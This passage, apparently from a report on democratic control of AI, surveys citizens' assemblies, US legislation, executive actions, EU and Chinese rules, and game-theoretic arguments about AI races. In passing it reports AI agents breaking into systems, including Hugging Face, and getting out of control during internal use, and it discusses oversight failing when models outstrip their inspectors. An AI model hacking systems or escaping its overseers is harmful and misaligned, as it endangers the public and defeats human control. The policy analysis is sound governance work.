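Governments began such deliberations earlier. In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator and health researchers in Manchester assembled two juries of 18 people. Each jury spent five days considering whether an AI system should explain its decisions if that made it less accurate. Jurors mostly put accuracy first for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but cared more about explanations for job applications and criminal justice. The regulator drew on these findings in its 2020 guidance to organisations, stressing that people's need for an explanation depends on the context.

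Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI while it chaired the Council of the European Union in 2024. From February to April, 60 people chosen by lot spent three weekends discussing what part AI should play in the EU and sent their conclusions to European leaders. But negotiators had already agreed on the terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved it in March, while the panel was still meeting. The panel could influence how Europe applied the Act, but it came too late to affect the main choices.

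Taiwan's timing was better. Fraudsters were using AI to make fake advertisements in which celebrities seemed to recommend investments. In March 2024 the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and selected about 450 volunteers to form a group that resembled the population. They met online in small groups moderated by software, and widely supported making platforms verify advertisers' identities. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires such checks and can make platforms that fail to act pay victims. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time of the assembly, has credited it with shaping the law. Fraud was already a major political issue, so Taiwan might have passed a similar law anyway, but the assembly showed ministers that the public would support strict rules.

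In 2025, California launched Engaged California, a state programme that copies parts of Taiwan's approach. Its first two exercises weren't about AI. One asked people affected by the Los Angeles fires how to rebuild, and the other asked state employees how to make government more efficient.

Ordinary public consultations, in which anyone can send comments, are much more common than these panels. *Lost in Translation* (2025) argues that policymakers who invite such comments on AI aren't really listening. It suggests that AI tools could help officials make sense of large numbers of replies and help citizens understand technical language. Even with these tools, officials may ignore the replies, and the people who reply are seldom typical of the public.

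### A citizens' track at the United Nations

None of the national exercises represents most of the people AI affects. The Collective Intelligence Project surveys people in about 70 countries several times a year, but no international body has to respond to the results.

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to change this by making citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Global Citizens' Assembly and Ovadya's AI & Democracy Foundation. They propose both local "community assemblies" and global deliberation. The campaign is aimed at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a series of meetings for governments and other groups that began in Geneva in July 2026.

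The campaign released a white paper around the time of the Geneva meeting. On 31 July it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue, with practical steps to support a citizens' track. In September it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington, to design a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies.

Local assemblies would be cheaper than flying a few hundred people to one city, and they could reach people who don't speak a major language. But someone would have to summarize the results from very different places and could easily leave out an unusual concern. The UN dialogue also can only give advice, not make rules for companies or states. Even if it accepted the campaign's proposals in full, citizens would have only an advisory role in it.

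### How many of them changed anything

The table groups repeated exercises by the same organisers.

| Process | Who took part | Change that outsiders can trace |
|---|---|---|
| British juries, 2019 | 36 people | Official guidance on explaining AI decisions |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023–24 | Ten teams and their participants | None to a model or rule |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | One principle used to train Claude |
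| Stanford's forums with Meta and others, from 2023 | 1,545 people in the first forum | None |
| Belgium's panel, 2024 | 60 people | None |
| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | About 450 people | Support for parts of an anti-fraud law |
| OpenAI's Model Spec studies, 2025 | About 1,000 people in each | Revisions to the Model Spec |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 29 people | None by the time the assembly finished |

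Four of the eight forums led to a documented change in a model or rule, and none led to a documented change in a budget. The count may be too low, since a forum can influence a product team without anyone reporting it. It may also be too high, because the evidence for two of the four relies on companies' descriptions of their own decisions, and a company might have made the same changes without consulting anyone.

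Participants in all eight processes could only advise, but the effects differed. Taiwan's assembly contributed to a law that can cost platforms money, while OpenAI's studies led to revisions that OpenAI was free to choose.

### Market research or a first step

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American expert on urban policy, described citizen participation as a ladder. Officials manage people's opinions on the bottom rungs and listen but promise nothing on the middle ones, which she called tokenism. Citizens hold real power on the top rungs. *The urban right to AI* (2026) puts many "participatory" AI projects on the middle rungs, including user surveys and one-off consultations that create no enforceable right to influence the result.

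The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, makes a similar criticism in *Why Most Efforts Towards "Democratic AI" Fall Short*. It argues that OpenAI's grant programme looks like market research, because OpenAI assumed the technology was here to stay and asked how AI could improve democracy rather than how to develop AI democratically. The institute also thinks that Anthropic's participants knew too little about language models, and cites vague proposals such as "AI should be more convenient". Anthropic used the participants' principles in only part of the training process and didn't ask them about the rest.

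One way to distinguish democracy from market research is to see whether participants can make the organiser do something it would prefer not to do. The companies' exercises do badly on this test. A principle about disabled users and a clearer rule on political content were probably easy for Anthropic and OpenAI to accept. The companies also didn't ask whether to release a model or how much risk to take, although Ovadya and colleagues think the democratic case is strongest for those decisions.

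The criticism that sponsors choose the question is weaker when the question is limited to what the sponsor can do. Snohomish County can decide whether its staff disclose their use of AI, but it can't regulate OpenAI. A panel with no limits on its topic would probably have produced recommendations that nobody in the county could carry out. Letting the sponsor choose is more dangerous when a company leaves out a decision that it could change and that others would question.

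Defenders can reply that advisory bodies have often led to changes in the law. The Warnock Committee could only make recommendations, but Parliament adopted its 14-day limit. In 2017, an assembly of 99 Irish citizens recommended permitting abortion, going further than many politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee studied its report, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 two-thirds of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

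The Irish assembly had no more formal power than the one in Snohomish. But it voted in public on specific recommendations, so everyone could see whether politicians followed them, and opposition parties could demand an explanation if they didn't. Voters then made the final decision and could have rejected the assembly's advice. People remember the Irish assembly partly because it succeeded, whereas France rejected or weakened most of its climate convention's proposals.

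These examples are good evidence that advice can influence a government. They are much weaker evidence about companies, because OpenAI has no opposition party to ask why it dropped a proposal, and its participants never voted on a joint recommendation whose rejection the public would notice. A company could partly fix this by publishing every recommendation with its reasons for accepting or rejecting it. This would take little effort, and the company would still make the final decision.

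## Elections, legislatures and executive power over AI since 2023

In autumn 2023, Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the United States Senate, held nine "AI Insight Forums" to ask technology executives and other guests what laws to write. The guests at the first included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, along with union leaders and civil rights campaigners. The press and the public couldn't attend, although AI companies were asking members of the public that year how chatbots should behave.

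In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall objecting to the Senate's closed-door AI forums before they began. They argue that the forums gave executives extraordinary access to senators, that nobody outside could check the executives' claims, and that the Senate never released a full record. The forums led to a 2024 report that recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and its safeguards. Hickok and Rotenberg criticise the report for including little on binding rules and mentioning data centres once.

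Politicians can try out a concession in private without being attacked for it, and the drafters of the US Constitution met in secret in 1787 partly for that reason. But they then published their draft and the states debated it before ratifying, a second stage that the forums did not have.

Hickok and Rotenberg also blame the secrecy for the failure of several bipartisan AI bills, whereas Schumer blamed Republicans. Secrecy was probably not the main cause, because Congress's public hearings on AI that year produced no major law either. The benefit of a public record is easier to show. In May 2023 Altman told senators in an open hearing that the government should license powerful models, and two years later he told them, again in public, that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Anyone can compare those two statements, but nobody can compare either with what he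 told senators at the forum.

### Orders and a voluntary accord

Presidents can act without Congress, but their successors can undo those actions just as quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. His order built on voluntary commitments from 15 companies, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order inviting companies to submit frontier models for review before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

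After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Trump met technology executives at the White House on 29 September. He and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The heads of Microsoft and the chip company AMD attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

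Each company that signed the White House's AI accord promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check these controls, and a committee of the company's board would oversee the process. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the signers as saying that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

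The accord is not currently legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both keep their word while testing quite different things. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that publicly promised outside audits and never held any. But it is hard to prove that a company has broken promises this vague.

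The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to the "Super Intelligence Force", the group that now coordinates the government's work on AI. Trump announced it on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It is meant to keep America ahead in AI and to manage the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others.

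Trump didn't specify what authority the group would have, and nothing the government had released by then gave it a role in enforcing the accord, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* points out. Clayton has said it will examine existing law and consider what Congress could do. But its members answer to a president who has ruled out federal regulation of AI. If they found a company ignoring the accord, they would have no duty to tell anyone outside the White House. In practice, companies still decide what to release, and the president can step in informally when he wants, as he did with GPT-5.6 in June.

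### Employees, states and local voters

People outside the White House have challenged this arrangement. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asking companies to let staff take concerns about risk to boards, regulators and outside experts without punishment. That September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, an AI safety bill, but he vetoed it.

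A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, a protection close to what the letter writers had wanted. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers.

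Companies complain that they could face 50 sets of rules. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House proposed a three-year ban on state laws about AI development, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the proposal could override all three state frontier developer laws.

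Residents have had a more direct say over data centres. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count by Ballotpedia and CNBC of 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November. Voters sided against the industry on all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra review of industrial projects. Hickok and Rotenberg report votes against the industry on 46 of 47 measures. The totals may differ because the counts included different measures, which ranged from outright bans to advisory votes.

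An approaching election can also change what a government does. In 2025 Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that the campaign group Public Citizen then found the state still issuing some, and officials shut down the automatic system responsible. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause was "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction. She won the election.

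### What the midterms can show

Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33% a "major" one. (Nazzaro and Frazin describe the question as about data centres alone.) In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

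Campaigners quickly claimed a mandate. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that more than 50 groups asked Democratic leaders to keep allies of the technology industry from chairing important committees. But when people vote on many issues at once, the result is weak evidence of what they want on any one of them.

In this invented election, voters care equally about three issues and choose the candidate they agree with on at least two:

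| Share of voters | Prefers on AI | Prefers on prices | Prefers on corruption | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Adams | Adams | Baker | Adams |
| 20% | Adams | Baker | Adams | Adams |
| 20% | Baker | Adams | Adams | Adams |
| 40% | Baker | Baker | Baker | Baker |
| Majority | Baker (60%) | Baker (60%) | Baker (60%) | Adams (60%) |

A candidate can win an election comfortably even though most voters prefer her opponent on every issue. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox, after Moisei Ostrogorski, a Russian scholar who criticised parties for bundling issues together. Such a winner would be wrong to claim a mandate for her AI policy, because most voters preferred her opponent's.

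The exit poll doesn't remove this problem. Voters could call several issues "major", so the 56% who gave one of the top two answers may include many who would have voted the same way if nobody had mentioned AI. The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked above AI among voters' concerns. Wiblin puts AI fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash. Industry groups spent heavily on candidates who favoured faster development, but Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that they struggled to turn the money into victories. This suggests support for the industry didn't help candidates much, though many of them may have lost for other reasons.

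Polls that ask only about AI are better evidence of what people think about it. An AP-NORC survey in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five wanted the government to keep safety rules even if they slowed development, including almost 80% of Republicans. These answers show broad support for caution, but not how much people would give up for it or whether they would prefer audits, a temporary halt or a ban.

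Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, says the local campaigns against data centres were mainly about electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure. A vote against a data centre is therefore not a vote on frontier models. A town can keep out a data centre, but the company can then train the same model in another town.

### What a bill has to get through

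A new federal law would need committees to take it up, majorities in both houses for the same text, and the president's signature. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate unless 60 senators vote to end it, a tactic known as the filibuster. A vetoed bill becomes law only if two-thirds of each house vote for it again.

The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill, counting independents who sit with the party.

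| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

Wiblin thinks 60 senators would probably support some AI bill, since Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have pushed for action. He expects overriding a veto to be much harder unless supporters weaken the bill.

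Most bills never reach a vote. AI touches defence, banking, education and much else, so many committees can claim jurisdiction over it. House leaders sent one AI bill in 2025 to 12 committees, according to Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025). Even one committee can block a bill, because its chair can decline to schedule it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would fine violators at least $1 million a day, went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) still listed that referral as the bill's latest action the following summer.

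The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, grew out of the June draft. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and hire an outside auditor every year. The developer could pay for the audit, but neither party could otherwise have a financial interest in the other. The very largest developers would also face assessment by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses and can exclude, and the accord has no comparable provisions.

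The bill would also make one official, a new under secretary of commerce who would write the rules, responsible for a difficult value judgement. It treats a model's risks as acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh the risk of catastrophe, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The under secretary could raise the computing power threshold above which the law applies but couldn't lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

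On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules. Offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

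*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most people would call such a system AGI, not superintelligence, and some would say the definition describes models already on sale. Courts would have to decide which systems it covers, and prison sentences would depend on their decisions.

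Neither bill had left committee by early December. Politico, cited by Lau and colleagues, reported that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. The Sanders and Casar bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were also pending. All unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

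### One committee or many

Some Democrats want Congress to create a committee just for AI. In November Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to bring the discussion into one place. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats, favoured a joint committee of both houses. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also argues for a joint committee, citing the danger of AI that automates AI research.

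Committee heads have less reason to support a select committee on AI. Ted Cruz, the Republican who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming Democratic chairs in the House were lobbying against a select panel to protect their jurisdiction. Schumer kept his post on 1 December without taking a position on the proposal, and lawmakers had still not settled the question by 4 December.

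Those chairs are defending their own power, but they also have a good argument. For three decades after 1946, Congress had a joint committee with sole control over nuclear legislation. Bills moved quickly, but when its members sided with the nuclear industry, no other committee was well placed to challenge them. An AI committee would be safer if other committees could still hold hearings and draft bills on AI too.

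Congress can also do a lot without the president. From January, Democratic chairs can issue subpoenas, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations lawmakers have promised. Wiblin suggests asking company staff under oath which models they are training and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. The Senate can reject nominees for relevant posts, and lawmakers can attach measures to bills a president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. In November, members of both parties were trying to use that bill to restrict chip sales to China. Hearings can provide the information needed for accountability, but senators can't order a company to withdraw a model.

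### Laws on a calendar, models on another

The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days after enactment to write the main rules, and developers a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. If it had become law on 23 July 2026, the day its sponsors introduced it, officials would have had until 19 January 2027 and developers until 23 July 2027. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 in June 2026, released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to release that model's successor in October.

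A legal duty to report incidents or allow audits applies to future AI models as well as current ones, so legislators don't need to update the law for every model. Legislative delay matters more before the first such law exists. It also matters when a rule depends on something that changes quickly, such as the computing power needed to build a dangerous model.

Legislatures can move quickly after a shock. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many members had little time to read it. Wiblin expects that overcoming a veto on AI will take an event at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face, and that by then the public will be angrier and the typical legislator in the debate will know less about AI. He therefore wants people to draft good laws now, while there is time to think. A bill that committees have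 already examined in public would be a much better starting point in a crisis than one written that week.

### Europe and China

The European Union regulates AI through a general law, the AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added duties for general-purpose models during negotiations. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models, partly to protect their own developers, but the rules survived in a reduced form. They took effect in August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them.

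The European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can challenge these decisions at the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Europeans therefore have some power over American developers that the developers did not grant them, but only while those companies want to sell in Europe.

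China's internet regulator acted much sooner, publishing draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and final rules that took effect that August. Providers of services that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The regulator relaxed some requirements after comments from companies and scholars. The draft would have made companies guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data, but the final version requires only that they take effective steps to improve both.

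| Rules | First proposed | Took effect | Who could overturn them |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules for generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | The central authorities |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | April 2021, as part of a wider law | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | EU legislators and courts |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | State legislators, courts or Congress |
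| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | State legislators, courts or Congress |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Not legally binding | Any signer can ignore it |

Chinese courts can hear claims against AI companies, and in 2024 one in Guangzhou held a provider liable for images that copied the character Ultraman. But people can't ask a court to strike down the country's AI rules, and no opposition party can campaign to replace the officials who wrote them, so it is up to those same officials to notice any mistakes in the rules.

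China's speed is also weaker evidence for central control than the dates suggest, because its rules dealt mainly with what chatbots tell the public. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. California's law came later, but it requires large developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from models they use only internally, and the FRONTIER Act would do something similar. OpenAI's agents first got out of control during internal use, even though California's law was already in force.

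## Arrangements that combine central capacity with democratic control

A legislature or citizens' assembly could set aims and limits, and a specialised body could act quickly within them. Other people could inspect that body, overrule it or end its mandate. Britain's embryo licensing authority works along these lines, within limits set by Parliament. For AI, Congress can decide in advance who may stop a training run, for what reasons and for how long. It can't vote on each run, because the company would probably finish before Congress could act.

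*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post from August 2026, considers the role of mini-publics. They are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept, because that work benefits from time and doesn't usually require diagnosing a technical emergency. The post proposes that assemblies settle such questions before an emergency and review decisions afterwards, but leave the response to others. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a personal blog post, is more optimistic about speed and claims that citizens' panels can reconvene quickly enough to keep up with technological change. The assembly in Snohomish County took three weekends, which is fast compared with passing a law but slow for decisions about a training run.

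### Safeguards for a body that can act alone

A specialised body can abuse its power, make mistakes or outlive its purpose, so it needs several safeguards:

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | The body uses an emergency power for unrelated purposes | A new danger falls outside the mandate |
| Several approvals for irreversible acts | One reckless or mistaken person decides for everyone | One holdout blocks something useful, or all the approvers rely on the same bad evidence |
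| Independent inspection | The body hides bad news or never receives it | Inspectors depend on a company for access |
| Sunset date | A temporary power becomes permanent | Legislators renew it without looking, or let it lapse too soon |
| Appeal | The body treats a company or person unfairly | Rich companies use appeals to delay every order |

The number of people who must approve an act should depend on how hard it is to undo. One official could safely have the power to pause a training run for three days, since the developer can resume it. Releasing a model's weights to the public should need approval from several people, because nobody can recall the weights once they have been downloaded.

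A temporary power can end on a set date or when a condition is met. The Sanders and Casar bills use a condition. According to Landes, they would pause AI systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations until a federal review process was running. People who wanted to prolong the pause could obstruct that process. If the pause instead had a fixed end date that only a public vote could extend, its supporters would have to defend it again. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause might be needed, perhaps for years, and wants an AI agency, but he opposes the bill's permanent ban.

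Ending a delegated power also has to be simple enough for the people entitled to end it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that delegation works because a legislature can monitor its agent and take the power back, and that an override must not require more ability than the body using it has. A legislature can let a mandate expire without understanding how a model works, but it would struggle to order a precise change to the model's training.

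Rost also warns that safeguards that normally work independently could fail together if an AI system became far more capable than the people overseeing it. If inspectors could no longer tell what a model was doing, the agency would act on a false report, a judge would review the same report, and legislators would use it to decide whether to renew the agency's mandate. Another committee would help only if its members had a different way to find out the truth.

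### A citizens' council for model constitutions

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes giving ordinary Americans a part in setting aims. A council of 100 randomly selected people would choose constitutions for AI models, similar to the one Anthropic wrote for Claude. The federal government would then buy only models whose developers had adopted one of the chosen constitutions.

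Members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three constitutions from a pool rather than write their own. AI companies, nonprofits and university programmes could submit entries, and so could members of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would check the entries for omissions and dangers and evaluate models trained on the chosen constitutions. If new capabilities made a constitution inadequate, CAISI could call the council back and suggest amendments.

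This would give citizens more power than the AI deliberations held so far, which were only advisory. A mistake by the council would also do limited damage, because developers could still sell models with other constitutions to private customers. Frazier expects many large firms and nonprofits to prefer the federal standard anyway.

The council would have much less control over its options. The Harvard Law Review's *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* defines co-governance as giving lay citizens some decision-making authority and some power over the agenda. Frazier's first council would have to choose among constitutions written by others, after a briefing compiled by experts from government and industry. If every constitution allowed a model to help build its successor, members who objected could not choose one that forbade it. Later councils could amend the constitutions.

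Developers could also adopt whichever of the three constitutions restricted them least, so the weakest one would be the standard in practice. A company that expected to build superintelligence first might decide that federal contracts weren't worth any restriction.

A bigger limit is that training may not produce the behaviour a constitution prescribes. OpenAI had published its Model Spec long before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The council would need to work alongside somebody who could decide whether a company should train or use a dangerous model at all.

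### Landemore and Tang's stag hunt

An American council also couldn't bind Chinese developers, and people often cite fear of China as a reason not to slow American ones. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang describe two connected races, one among companies and one between the United States and China. They think ending the race between the countries would remove the companies' best excuse for continuing to race each other.

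Landemore and Tang argue that the AI races look more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, a parable from Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They would all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will go after the hare. Here the stag is AI progress slow enough to be made safe, and the hare is the lead that a company or country gets by racing.

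These invented payoffs show the choice for one of two countries:

| | The other country paces | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

If a country thinks the other will pace with probability p, pacing is worth 4p on average, while racing is worth 3. Pacing is therefore better only if p is above 3/4. Two countries that would both prefer to slow down will race if each sees only a 70% chance that the other will slow down.

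Larger groups need even more trust. If there are six companies and one defector is enough to make pacing fail, each company must be more than 75% sure that all five rivals will pace. If the rivals decide independently, it must be about 94% sure of each one.

Inspection can make a promise more believable, which raises p. It also makes misplaced trust less harmful, because a country that sees its rival racing can soon start racing too. If early warning raises the payoff from pacing alone from 0 to 2, the expected payoff from pacing is 4p + 2(1 − p). A country then needs to be only 50% confident that its rival will pace too.

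Landemore and Tang therefore want verification and a witness that every party believes. Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI could provide some verification, but the companies hire them and define the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust the result. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution but have no common benchmark. Landemore and Tang propose, as the witness, a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

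### What a global assembly could decide

A global assembly could set the pace of development by deciding how much risk is acceptable and what developers must demonstrate before they go further. Its members couldn't find a secret training run themselves, so they would need technical inspectors. Governments would have to enforce the assembly's limits, since they have the power to close a data centre or block a shipment of chips.

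Assurance would be enough only if the payoffs form a stag hunt. If racing while the other country paces yields 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing then yields 5 rather than 4 if the other country paces, and 3 rather than 0 if it races, so a country will race even if it completely trusts its rival to pace.

A penalty for racing could turn the game back into a stag hunt. Suppose lost trade or chips lowers a country's payoff from racing by 2, so that it gets 3 if it races alone and 1 if both race. Each country then paces if it is more than 50% confident that the other will pace. But if inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be 4 to have the same average effect.

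Governments may also disagree about which game they are playing. Suppose a lead is worth 6 if all goes well and nothing after a catastrophe. A government that thinks racing has a one-in-six chance of catastrophe values racing alone at 5 and so faces a prisoner's dilemma, while one that puts the chance at one in two values racing alone at 3 and faces a stag hunt. Evidence about the danger of racing could therefore encourage cooperation as much as evidence about a rival's behaviour.

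According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), President Trump dismissed the warnings in Amodei's September essay on pacing as exaggerated, and China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition". Amodei thinks developers in democracies can slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows. He wants to keep restricting China's access to chips, partly to allow a slowdown, but the Chinese government could easily see those restrictions as another way of racing.

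Landemore has also outlined a less demanding plan, in which a global agreement would have no legal force. In August 2026, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposed a worldwide consultation in three stages:

- AI companies would use their chatbots to ask huge numbers of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and produce a draft within months.
- People would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators.
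- Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace it.

Landemore compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable chip supplies. This threat would work better against small countries than against the United States, which, according to The Korea Times, has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity.

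She admits that the companies' users may not represent humanity and that AI models can narrow the range of human moral views. She responds that early democratic constitutions also excluded people, including women, and that later generations corrected them. Those corrections took more than a century in many countries, so the precedent is weak reassurance about a technology that might leave much less time to make them.

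Powerful countries could also find a representative assembly hard to accept. If an assembly of 100 matched the world's population, about 17 members would come from China and four from the United States. Americans might object to having so little influence over their own companies, while Chinese members might not feel free to criticise their government.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for emphasising random selection and deliberation, and calls for more attention to lasting democratic publics. A temporary assembly disbands after it reports, so it cannot keep pressing a government that ignores its advice, as parties, unions and campaign groups can. A permanent assembly would partly answer this objection. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, described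 efforts to set one up, though its first topic was to be climate change.

Democracy Without Borders reports that Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have also suggested that a worldwide assembly could replace OpenAI's board or sit alongside it. This would give citizens legal power over at least one company. But legal power might not be enough, as it wasn't when the board tried to remove Sam Altman. An assembly would also need support from employees, investors or a court.

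### One international body or overlapping regulators

Governments that agreed on a limit would still have to choose who applies it. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of international organisations to compare a single global body with several separate ones.

A central body is useful when separate organisations might work against one another. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protected the ozone layer partly by encouraging a switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Nobody had authority over both ozone depletion and climate change, and governments took almost 30 years to agree to correct the mistake. A single body also saves money and makes participation easier, since poor countries and campaign groups can't send experts to dozens of meetings.

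Such a body can take a long time to create. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. In 1947, it took 19 countries eight months of trade talks to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be especially slow, because a few countries have far more at stake than the others and companies know more about AI than governments do.

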